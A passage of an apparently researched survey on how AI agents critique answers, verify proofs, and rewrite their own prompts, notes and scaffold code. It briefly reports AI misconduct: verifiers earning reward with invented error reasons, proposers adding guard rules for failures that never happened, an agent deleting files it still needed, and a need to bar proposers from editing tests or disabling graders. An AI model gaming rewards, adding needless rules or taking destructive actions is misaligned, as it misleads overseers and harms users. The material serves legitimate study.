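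Even these gains are probably overstated. Accuracy on these questions starts low, so revision easily corrects more answers than it spoils. The selection also puts voting at a disadvantage, because the most common answer to such a question is often wrong. On GPQA, voting among Gemma's answers lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 16.2%.

Additional levels of critique preserved whatever the lower levels agreed on and were little better than chance at settling disagreements. When both of the answers or critiques that Qwen read were wrong, it reached the right answer 1.1% of the time as a critic, 1.6% as a second-order critic and 1.3% as a third-order critic. Gemma's figures fell from 13.6% to 2.7%. When one input was right and the other wrong, Qwen chose correctly only 52% to 56% of the time at every level.

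### Checking whether reported errors are real

A check on a critique can be narrower than answering the question again. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek describe a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs in ordinary prose. Its verifier reads a proof, lists the problems it finds and gives a score of 1 (rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They first trained the verifier by rewarding it for scores close to those given by human experts.

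That reward had a loophole. Suppose a proof deserves 0 because it relies on a false lemma. A verifier that gives it 0 while complaining about a division by zero that never occurs still earns the full reward. Shao and colleagues closed the loophole with meta-verification, in which a second check judges whether the reported problems exist and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a sample of the verifier's reports, and reinforcement learning on those grades produced a meta-verifier. The verifier's reward then became

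$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

where s′ is the verifier's score, s the expert's, and the last factor the meta-verifier's grade for the report. Because the factors multiply, a right score with an invented reason can now earn nothing.

Meta-verification raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The quality figures aren't an independent measurement, because the meta-verifier produced them and the verifier was trained to get high ratings from it. Better reports still matter when an agent revises its work, because it acts on the problems they list and not on the score.

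Meta-verification can remove false alarms, but it can't find errors the verifier missed. To catch these, Shao and colleagues run the verifier many times on the same proof. When a run reports problems, several meta-verifications vote on whether the report is valid. The proof receives the lowest score from any run if enough of the reports giving that score are judged valid, and a score of 1 if no run finds a valid problem. Unclear cases go to experts or are discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with expert judgement in spot checks.

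In the same work, when the proof-writing model had to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore also rewarded it for honest self-assessment, using the verifier and meta-verification to grade its comments. The final model, which both writes and assesses proofs, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using heavy computation that included 64 verifications per candidate proof. This result doesn't show how much meta-verification contributed, because the system also relied on large-scale sampling and a trained verifier.

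Later work confirms that models can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to check 888 university-level proofs that experts had already annotated. GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs, but only 55.1% when its explanation also had to match the experts'. The average drop across models was 12.3 percentage points.

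Kong and colleagues graded the explanations using the open model gpt-oss-120b as a meta-verifier, with access to the experts' analysis. It agreed with human graders 96.7% of the time. When the same model checked proofs without that analysis, it rejected only 38.7% of the invalid ones. The two figures measure different tasks, but the gap is still large enough to matter. The model's success at judging critiques with the experts' analysis is little evidence of how well it would judge them without it.

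Outside mathematics, researchers call this approach meta-judging. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys several favourable results. In Meta-Rewarding, one model answers prompts, judges the answers, judges its own judgements and then trains on the resulting preferences. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, although another language model picks the winners on that benchmark. In a second method, several models grade each judgement and discard those below a threshold. This raised precision by more than 15%, but discarding doubtful cases can raise precision without improving any judgement. Silva and colleagues consider the approach promising, but list biases shared between models among the unsolved problems.

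### Critiques written with the answer in view

SCRIT, a training method from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), gives the model outside information before it writes a critique. When Qwen2.5-72B criticised mathematical solutions unaided, it often approved faulty steps, which Tang and colleagues call rubber-stamping. They therefore had it analyse a correct reference solution first, then criticise another solution step by step and write a corrected version.

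Next, the model validated its own critique by checking the corrected solution for errors. This filter is meant to remove critiques that approve every step and then reject the final answer because it differs from the reference. Unlike DeepSeek's meta-verifier, it does not inspect the reported errors themselves, so a SCRIT critique that blames the wrong step could still pass if the correction is sound. The validating model is also given only the problem and the correction, not the reference, so this step relies on the same unaided judgement that had approved bad solutions.

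About 51% of the critiques survived, ranging from 92% on GSM8K's school arithmetic to 27% on olympiad problems. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on a balanced selection of them, leaving out the reference solutions so that it would learn to work without them. They measured how often the model reached a correct answer after criticising and correcting a solution. On deliberately incorrect solutions, the rate rose from 39.7% to 50.0%. On the model's own solutions, which is the case that matches an agent reviewing its own work, it rose only from 61.7% to 62.9%, and most of that gain came from one of the eight datasets.

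In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) included second-order critiques in the training data. Qwen2.5-72B criticised each step of a solution, then either checked the step by another method or looked for flaws in its first critique. The researchers kept a solution only if the second verdict on every step matched human labels, and merged each pair of critiques into one. In the resulting data, the second critique corrected a wrong verdict in 1,303 of the 27,806 first critiques. Because the filter discarded any solution with a wrong second verdict, these counts can't show how often the second critique replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

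Fine-tuning the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on about 4,500 such examples raised its average F1 score for locating errors from 34.1 to 54.1, and reinforcement learning on human-labelled steps raised it to 67.1. F1 here combines accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions, and is low if either is low. On 500 MATH problems, a 7B solver's accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% when it revised with the untrained critic's feedback, but rose to 77.2% with feedback from the trained critic, DeepCritic. The longer critiques and the human labels also contributed, so the improvement can't be credited to the second look alone.

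### Shared blind spots

The value of a chain of critics depends on how strongly their mistakes are correlated. Suppose a critic and a second-order critic each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, only 16% of errors get past both. If every level misses the same errors, 40% get through no matter how many levels there are.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured this between authors and judges, using 37 models and nine benchmarks. Their measure, verifier gain, is the improvement from drawing new answers until the judge accepts one. If a is the author's accuracy, T the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the gain is

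$$\frac{aT}{aT + (1-a)F} - a$$

Suppose an author is right 60% of the time and a judge accepts 90% of the right answers. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, accuracy among accepted answers is about 22 points higher than the author's. If it accepts 60% of them, the gain falls to about 9 points.

Models gained the most when a model from another family judged their answers, and the least when they judged their own. The more closely the judge's own solutions resembled those of the model it was judging, the more wrong answers it accepted. Training for reasoning made models better at judging answers from other families but worse at judging their own.

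Self-checking may also gain little because reasoning models already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of answers from Qwen3 models, but in only 1% to 2% of answers from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. This habit can explain the small gains from self-checking, but not why judges from other model families were more likely to accept a wrong answer when they were more similar to the model that wrote it. A blind spot shared by the judge and the model that wrote the answer can explain both findings.

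Using a different model reduces the problem without removing it. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared them with the majority verdict of 100 people. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi}$$

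With φ at 0.391, the nine judges provide the equivalent of 2.18 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could never raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Some of these items are ambiguous enough to divide people, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a defensible reading. But Kohli found a similar figure, 2.0, on a test of choosing the better of two responses. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts ten open-weight judges at about 3.5 independent votes, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed didn't eliminate the shared errors. These judges voted separately, whereas judges in a chain read each other's reasoning, which could help them notice a mistake or persuade them to repeat it.

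Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may come from adding a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Because the errors were planted, the experiment compares the two reviewers' blind spots but doesn't test whether a model overlooks the mistakes it naturally makes.

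Having the same model critique its work in a fresh session, without the conversation in which it wrote the work, made no significant difference in Song's data. Song's earlier *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026) reports that further rounds of review found somewhat more real errors but produced 62% more false alarms, as reviewers with no real errors left to find began reporting false ones. Song's later paper doesn't rely on that conclusion, so the earlier result is only weak evidence that extra rounds do harm.

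## How do agents rewrite their own prompts and notes?

An agent has to store a lesson to use it in later tasks, and the easiest place is the text the model reads before it starts work, such as a system prompt, a file of notes or a written procedure. Drafting a new version takes seconds, so most of the effort goes into testing it. Researchers measure that effort in rollouts. A rollout is one attempt at one task, including its scoring.

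### From scores to written feedback

The first methods relied mainly on scores. OPRO (Yang et al., 2023) gives a language model a list of earlier prompts with their scores, plus a few sample tasks, and instructs it to write a prompt that would score higher. The model can change the whole instruction, but it gets no explanation of why an attempt failed. Promptbreeder (Fernando et al., 2023) keeps a population of prompts in which higher-scoring prompts replace lower-scoring ones. A model rewrites the prompts by following separate "mutation prompts", and it rewrites those as well, so the system revises a small part of its own improvement procedure.

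DSPy, a programming framework from 2023, lets a developer describe an agent as a set of model calls with stated inputs and outputs, and leaves the wording of the prompts to an optimiser. Its best-known optimiser, MIPRO (now MIPROv2), chooses the instructions and worked examples for each call together. It does this with Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the scores so far to choose which combination to try next. In TextGrad, a model gives written criticism of the agent's output instead of just a score, traces the criticism back to the prompt that produced the output, and rewrites that prompt.

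### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combined written criticism with a population of prompts. The name is short for Genetic-Pareto. Each round goes as follows:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs the agent on a few search tasks, keeping the full traces.
2. A feedback function returns a score for each attempt and, where possible, text such as a compiler's error message.
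3. A model reads the prompt, traces, scores and feedback, reasons in words about which instructions led to success or failure, and writes a new prompt. If the agent makes several kinds of model call, GEPA revises their prompts in turn.
4. The agent attempts the same few tasks with the new prompt. GEPA drops the prompt if the score hasn't risen.
5. A prompt that passes joins the pool, and the agent attempts every validation task with it.

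When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the validation tasks.

GEPA expanded one agent's prompt from a single line to most of a page. The agent had to write a second search query after reading a summary of what its first search found. The original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version includes instructions to look for documents that the first search missed and not to paraphrase the question. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish and the question is about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

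In the first step, GEPA doesn't simply pick the prompt with the best average. It considers every prompt that has the top score on at least one validation task, and removes any that another prompt matches or beats on all of them. What remains is a Pareto front. Suppose the pool holds three prompts, scored on three tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
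| B | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.60 |

A leads on two tasks and B on one. C leads on none, so GEPA won't revise it, although its average is well above B's. GEPA picks A with probability 2/3 and B with probability 1/3, in proportion to the number of tasks each leads. Suppose it picks B and the revised prompt, D, scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. D has the best average so far, 0.73, and it removes B from the front because it does at least as well on every task. A search that always revised the prompt with the best average would have revised A instead and never found D.

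In tests on four tasks with the open model Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule for choosing which prompt to revise raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always revising the best prompt raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping the top four prompts raised it by 5.1.

### GEPA against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with MIPROv2 and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the model's weights. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts on each task. The table gives test scores for Qwen3 8B on two retrieval tasks (HotpotQA and HoVer), instruction following (IFBench), delegating requests without leaking private details (PUPA), and two sets of mathematics problems.

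| Task | Before | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

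GEPA gained 9.6 points on average, compared with 3.7 for GRPO and 2.6 for MIPROv2. It used slightly fewer rollouts on all six tasks combined than GRPO used on one. The paper's headline figure of 35 times fewer rollouts is a best case from IFBench, where GEPA reached its best prompt after 678 rollouts. On average, GRPO's rollout budget was about six times GEPA's. GEPA uses most of its rollouts to score prompts on validation tasks. It found its best prompts with only 79 to 737 rollouts on the tasks it learns from.

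The advantage over reinforcement learning varies by benchmark. It is 19 points on HotpotQA and 14 on HoVer, where a prompt can specify what to search for, but less than one point on LiveBench-Math. On AIME, reinforcement learning scored 6 points higher. Good instructions probably help less when the difficulty is in the mathematics itself.

On GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA raised the average from 53.0 to 65.2, ahead of TextGrad at 59.1 and MIPROv2 at 58.7. An optional step that merges prompts from different lines of revision added another point for GPT-4.1 Mini. With Qwen3 8B, however, it produced an IFBench prompt that scored 28.2, well below the starting prompt's 36.9.

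### Notes that grow by small edits

GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's, which Agrawal and colleagues count as an advantage because short prompts are cheaper to run. But Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Context Engineering* that optimisers drift towards short, general advice and lose the details an agent needs, such as the quirks of a particular tool.

Zhang and colleagues also describe a more sudden loss, context collapse, which can happen when a model rewrites all of its notes at every step. Their example uses Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which an agent keeps its own notes. The agent was working on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in apps such as email. After 60 steps the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the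 agent scored without notes. This is a single case, and they don't say how often context collapse happens.

Their own method, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the whole text. It divides the work among three roles, all of which the same model can fill:

- The **generator** attempts a task and marks which of the existing notes helped or misled it.
- The **reflector** reads the trace and extracts specific lessons, sometimes over several passes.
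- The **curator** turns the lessons into a few short entries. One might say, for instance, that an email tool returns its results a page at a time.

Each entry in the file has an identifier and two counters that track how often it has been helpful or harmful. Ordinary code merges new entries and removes near-duplicates, so a poor summary can't erase the other entries.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 in every role, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE used 357 rollouts, compared with GEPA's 1,434, partly because it doesn't test each change before keeping it. Most of the gain seems to come from the itemised notes, since a version with no separate reflector and only one pass through the training tasks still gained 12.7 of the 17 percentage points. Adding the reflector gained another 1.7 points, and repeating the passes gained 2.6 more.

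ACE doesn't test each change, so it depends on accurate feedback. On AppWorld, it gained almost as much without the correct answers as with them, because the agent could see whether its code ran. FiNER, a financial labelling task, provides no such signal. When ACE updated its notes after each FiNER question without the correct answer, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the correct answers, it rose to 76.7%.

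The best length for the notes probably depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues say that HotpotQA often needs only brief instructions. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) presents a successor to ACE that also revises the note-writing routine, which ACE keeps fixed. Its notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens across tasks, and it reached a higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer rollouts.

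### A limit on each edit

Many agents now load skill documents, which set out the steps for a type of task, when they apply, what to check and how to present the answer. In an example from *Synapse* (2026), a financial report gives a company's turnover as "41,809.82 crores", but the agent follows its skill and answers "41,809.82", leaving out the word that multiplies the figure by ten million. Changing one line of the skill would fix this, whereas rewriting the whole document could damage instructions that work.

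*SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) therefore limits how much a document can change at once, much as engineers limit the step size when training a neural network. The executor attempts a batch of 40 tasks. The proposer reads the failures and successes separately, in groups of eight, and suggests passages to add, delete or replace. Reading in groups helps it tell recurring mistakes from isolated ones. It then merges the suggestions, ranks them and applies at most four, a cap that falls to two as the run goes on.

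The revised document must score strictly higher than the current one on a separate set of validation tasks. The program records rejected edits and the damage they did, and gives the proposer that record for the rest of the epoch (one pass through the training tasks). After each epoch, the proposer compares how the old and new documents did on the same tasks and writes longer-term guidance, which must pass the same validation test. It also keeps private notes on which kinds of edit tend to work.

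The finished documents are 300 to 2,000 tokens long and include only one to four accepted edits. With them, GPT-5.5's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 82.3%.

The evidence that the cap helps is weak. Removing it lowered scores by 1.8 to 4.0 points on three benchmarks. But on one of them, a set of research-level mathematics questions, two runs with apparently identical settings scored 61.3% and 56.5%, and a cap of 16 edits did better than either. Removing both the longer-term guidance and the private notes had a much clearer effect on spreadsheet tasks, lowering the score from 77.5% to 55.0%.

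### Rules for failures that never happened

An attempt may fail because of bad instructions or because of an accident, such as a mistyped search pattern or a tool that timed out once. Shah and Kathrotia, who found prompt reflection less effective than gated code changes, argue that a proposer can't tell from one trace which of these happened. The proposer then adds a rule that no later task needs.

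In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a proposer would invent a failure. They gave five models the logs of a simple board game and a menu of four possible additions to the agent's scaffold, one of which blocked violations of an unnamed "special rule". In the main test, every move was legal and marked as legal in the log, so the right response was to add nothing.

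The models added the guard in all 60 runs where the log contained a real violation and in none of the 60 where the moves showed no pattern. When a few games happened to repeat a square, which breaks no rule of this game, they added the guard in 15 of 60 runs and cited violations that hadn't occurred. Glm-5.1 accounted for 11 of those 15 runs, and two of the five models never made the mistake.

The invention depended on three conditions. The pattern had to resemble a rule from familiar board games, since three other patterns produced no false guards in 180 runs. The instructions had to say that the games were failures and leave open whether the stated rules were complete. Changing either part of the instructions eliminated the false guards.

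Wang and colleagues then ran a four-round loop that could add guards but not remove them. Its instructions no longer mentioned failures, and it kept any change that didn't lower the score. The loop adopted the useless guard in 11 of 60 runs. Requiring the score to rise, as SkillOpt does, reduced this to 2 of 60, both times because the guard came with real fixes. When the proposer had to cite a failure that an independent check confirmed, the loop never adopted the guard and still adopted every real fix.

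The proposers in this experiment chose from a menu and wrote no prompt text, so the experiment tests prompt rewriting only indirectly. The false guard also did no harm in the game, but a needless rule in a prompt can do harm because the model has to read it on every task.

### Files that only grow

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, tracked 247,694 instructions in files that tell coding agents how to work in a project. Both people and agents maintain these files, which came from 1,867 GitHub repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its life, and the median file ended with 39. About two thirds of the deleted instructions were lost in rewrites that removed at least three quarters of a file. Files grew by 2.8% per change before a rewrite and 4.8% after.

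Chakrabarti attributes this to maintainers forgetting why an instruction is there. They can't safely delete an instruction without knowing what it prevents, though they can easily add one. Removing instructions one at a time doesn't reliably show which ones matter, because if two both tell the agent to run the tests, its behaviour changes only when both are removed. A complete check would have to test every subset, about 550 billion for a file of 39 instructions.

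The argument can be put in a formula. Suppose a maintainer deletes an instruction only while someone remembers the reason for it, and the chance of that shrinks by a constant factor with each change to the file. The chance of deletion at age a is then at most $e^{-ba}$, where b is the rate of forgetting. These chances add up to a finite total over all ages, so some share S of the instructions is never deleted. If each change adds A new ones, the expected size after t changes is roughly

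$$\mathbb{E}|D_t| \approx A\,S\,t$$

and the file grows without limit even if the project's needs stay the same. Chakrabarti estimates from the repositories that half of the reasons are lost within about three changes and that S is 74.5%. Older instructions were indeed less likely to be deleted, which counts against the idea that files fill up with outdated rules that people later clear away. The data are observational, though, and can't show directly what anyone remembered.

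Chakrabarti tested the explanation on prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as using a word exactly five times. The requirements were hidden, and a maintainer model had to rebuild each prompt from vague reports of failure. In one version, the maintainer could attach a comment to each instruction recording the failure behind it. Later maintainers saw the comments, but the executor didn't. After 51 rounds, the prompts with comments had 1.4% more instructions than the originals, and those without had 211% more. Both met 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with 86% for the original prompts. Comments therefore kept the prompts short without making the maintainer much better at identifying the requirements.

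More capable maintainers let prompts grow more. Without comments, Claude Haiku 4.5 ended with 1.7 times as many instructions as the original, and Claude Opus 5 with 6.7 times as many. A maintainer modelled on ACE also wrote longer prompts than one with comments, and the executor met fewer of the requirements. That test lasted only six rounds and treated every entry as mandatory, whereas ACE's notes are advice that the model can ignore when it doesn't apply.

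### Which rules help?

Surplus rules may not stop an agent from solving tasks. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, collected 679 rule files from GitHub and ran Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.6, on 58 SWE-bench Verified tasks that it solved only some of the time. The agent solved between 59% and 67% of them whether it had no rules or as many as 50. This doesn't contradict Chakrabarti, who measured whether the model followed each instruction, because an agent can ignore a style rule and still fix the bug.

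The advice to tell coding agents what not to do comes from the same study. Zhang and colleagues started with 18 carefully chosen rules and removed them one at a time, testing each version on 35 tasks. Removing any of three rules, all prohibitions, lowered the success rate by more than 5 points. Removing the rule against refactoring unrelated code had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by 20 points. The four rules whose removal raised the success rate by more than 5 points were all positive instructions, such as "follow code style". Removing any of the other 11 made little difference.

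This evidence is suggestive at best. On 35 tasks, a net change of two tasks is enough to pass the 5-point threshold. The split between prohibitions and instructions has a p-value of 0.029 at that threshold, but about 0.13 in a test without a threshold. The result also doesn't show that procedural advice is bad. When Zhang and colleagues compared sets of ten rules by type, rules about process, such as investigating the cause when tests fail, did best at 63.8%. Rules about software architecture did worst at 53.4%, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

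Zhang and colleagues found that rule files picked at random helped as much as carefully chosen rules. Both raised the success rate from 50.0% to 63.8%. They attribute the gain to the mere presence of rules making the agent more careful, but it could also be due to chance. In their experiment on the number of rules, the agent solved 60.3% of the same 58 tasks with no rules. Two runs without rules therefore differed by 10.3 points, compared with the reported gain of 13.8 points.

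Irrelevant text can do harm, however. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for additions that would lower a model's score without contradicting the task. A few remarks about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model printed the placeholder from the answer format instead of an answer. Ordinary clutter is unlikely to do so much damage, since this text came from a deliberate search. But nobody would have predicted the effect from reading the prompt, which is a good reason to test edits by running the agent.

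*What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) reviews controlled studies of instruction files, which had conflicting results on whether the files make agents more successful or cheaper to run. It also cites work on agent skills in which most of the gain came from rules that name a specific command or file path. If this holds more widely, the content of a rule matters more than the random files suggest.

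## How does an agent search over the code of its scaffold?

Scaffold code takes effect even if the model would ignore the same rule written in its prompt. Code also controls things that instructions can't, such as how many turns the agent gets and how much of an old log stays in its input. But code is harder to rewrite than a prompt.

The first searches over agent code covered only part of the scaffold. In ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems), which Hu, Lu and Clune published in 2024, a meta agent reads an archive of earlier agents, each written as a program, and programs a new one. AFlow, from the same year, searches over workflows, which are programs that arrange several model calls. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of versions and spends most trials on promising branches while still trying others. Shah and Kathrotia point out that both systems change how calls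 are arranged but not the runtime code inside each agent, such as the checks it runs before stopping.

### Meta-Harness

Meta-Harness searches over the whole program. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, each scaffold is a single Python file that controls the prompts, the retrieval of stored material, the memory and the order of model calls. The proposer is the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6. A search goes as follows:

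1. The system tests a few existing scaffolds on the search tasks. It gives each one a folder containing its source code, scores and full traces.
2. The proposer explores the folders with ordinary terminal commands, and decides for itself which files to open.
3. It works out what probably went wrong and writes one or more new scaffolds. These can be small edits to an earlier version or complete rewrites.
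4. A quick test discards any scaffold that doesn't run.
5. A separate program tests the others on the search tasks and saves the results in new folders for the next round.

A typical run evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and takes a few hours. When context length matters as well as accuracy, the system keeps a Pareto front of the two. The proposer has no access to the test-set results.

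GEPA, described in the previous section, uses a fixed rule to choose which prompt to revise. Meta-Harness has no such rule and lets its proposer draw on any earlier version. Lee and colleagues estimate that GEPA's proposer works from about 8,000 tokens of evidence per step, whereas a single evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce 10 million, more than any model could read at once. In a search on Terminal-Bench 2.0, Meta-Harness's proposer opened a median of 82 files per round, of which about 40% were source code and another 40% were traces.

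People still influence the search by writing the proposer's standing instructions, which cover the folder layout, its goals and what the proposer must not change. Lee and colleagues found that improving these instructions helped more than changing the number of rounds or candidates.

### Results on three kinds of task

The first test was text classification. The model GPT-OSS-120B received labelled examples one at a time, stored what it needed and then labelled new cases. In the three datasets, it had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients needed to make a molecule. The scaffold that Meta-Harness selected averaged 48.6%, which was 7.7 points more than ACE, the note-keeping method from the previous section. It used 11,400 tokens of context, compared with 50,800 for ACE. It scored 16 points higher than ACE on criminal charges and 9 higher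 on diseases, but 2 lower on molecules.

The selected program builds one prompt that lists every valid label, gives the most relevant stored example for each, and then shows pairs of similar examples with different labels to help the model tell the labels apart. The search also found a program that scored 40.1%, close to ACE's 40.9%, with about an eighth of the selected program's context. This program asks the model for a draft label, retrieves five stored examples with that label and five without it, and asks whether to change the answer, which amounts to self-critique with outside evidence. On nine other classification datasets, the selected program averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE.

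In the second test, the scaffold had a library of about 535,000 solved mathematics problems, and the search had to find a way to choose which ones to show the model. The scaffold it found sorts each new problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or a general category, and uses a different retrieval rule for each. For combinatorics, it fetches 20 problems by keyword, removes near-duplicates and picks three based on similarity and difficulty.

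On 200 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, this raised the average accuracy of five models by 4.7 points, from 34.1% to 38.8%. Lee and colleagues call all five models held-out, but they had used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to select the scaffold. Most of the gain came from having a library, since plain keyword retrieval gained 3.4 points. Showing the five problems closest in meaning gained 4.0 points, although it slightly lowered the scores of two models.

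The third test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, where the search started from two strong open scaffolds, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Claude Opus 4.6, the new scaffold passed 76.4% of tasks, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, it passed 37.6%, compared with 33.7%. The new scaffold ranked first among Haiku 4.5 agents on the leaderboard and second among Opus 4.6 agents. ForgeCode led the Opus 4.6 agents with 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues couldn't reproduce that score from its public code.

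This is the weakest of the three results, because the search and the final score used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that splitting such a small benchmark would have left too little to learn from. They also checked the new code for text copied from particular tasks, which can reveal hard-coded answers but not a scaffold that was selected through luck. The 1.7-point gain on Opus 4.6 equals about one and a half tasks.

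### Why the proposer needs the traces

To find out what made the search work, Lee and colleagues repeated the classification search with less information. The table gives accuracy on the search tasks, in per cent.

| What the proposer could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

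With the traces, even the median scaffold was better than the best one found without them. Summaries written by a model didn't make up for the missing traces. Lee and colleagues also had the same proposer write scaffolds independently, with no search history, and these scored a median of 34.0% and a best of 44.2%. A history of code and scores alone therefore gave almost no benefit. The comparison covers only one kind of task and seems to rest on a single search per condition, but the difference is large.

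The log of a ten-round search on Terminal-Bench shows how a proposer can use this material. The starting scaffold scored 64.4%. The first candidate removed stray markers from the terminal output and added a check for repetitive loops, and the second also changed how the agent confirms that it has finished. Both used a new prompt that told the agent to clean up after itself. They scored 58.9% and 57.8%.

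In the third round, the proposer noticed that both failures involved the new prompt and concluded that the agent had been deleting files it still needed. The proposer restored the old prompt but kept the marker fix and the loop check, and the revised scaffold scored 63.3%. Three further changes to the prompt and control code also lowered the score.

In the seventh round the proposer stopped changing the existing behaviour and instead added a command that runs before the model's first turn. The command lists the working directory, the installed programming languages and package managers, and the available memory. Agents normally spend two to four turns finding this out. The addition took about 80 lines and produced the best candidate of the search. The finished scaffold did better than Terminus-KIRA on 7 of the 89 tasks, and all 7 needed specialised software that might not be installed.

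Separating two changes made together is sound practice, and a proposer given only the latest score couldn't have done it. The diagnosis is less certain, because some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

### Edits that come with a prediction

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the proposer more structure. The scaffold keeps seven kinds of component in separate files: the system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs before or after each model or tool call), skills, sub-agents and long-term memory. The starting version has one tool, the command shell. The proposer can't alter the tests, the model's settings or the records of earlier runs, so it can't raise the score by switching models or disabling the grader.

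In each round, the agent attempts every task twice. A second agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task. The proposer starts from those reports and can check the original traces. For each edit, it must state the failure behind it, the suspected cause, the tasks the edit should fix and the tasks it might break. In the next round, the system compares these predictions with the results and reverses edits that didn't work.

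GPT-5.4 filled all three roles. Ten rounds of search took about 32 hours and raised the scaffold's pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's human-designed Codex scaffold scored 71.9%, and ACE scored 68.9% from the same starting point. This search, too, used all 89 tasks for both selection and scoring. With no further changes, the finished scaffold solved 75.6% of issues on SWE-bench Verified, barely more than the original's 75.2%, but it used 12% fewer tokens.

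The proposer was much better at predicting which tasks its edits would fix than which they would break. About 34% of the tasks it expected to fix were fixed in the next round, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. It foresaw only 11% of the tasks that its edits broke, about twice the random rate, so it had to run the agent to find out what an edit would break.

Lin and colleagues then put the new components into the original scaffold one at a time. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

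| Scaffold | All 89 tasks | 30 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| With new memory only | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| With new tools only | 73.0 | 46.7 |
| With new middleware only | 71.9 | 50.0 |
| With new system prompt only | 67.4 | 46.7 |
| With all four | 77.0 | 53.3 |

The separate gains from the three successful components added up to 11.1 points, but all four components together gained only 7.3. On hard tasks, the memory alone scored 10 points higher than the full scaffold. Lin and colleagues think this is because several components make the agent recheck its work, which uses up turns on long tasks.

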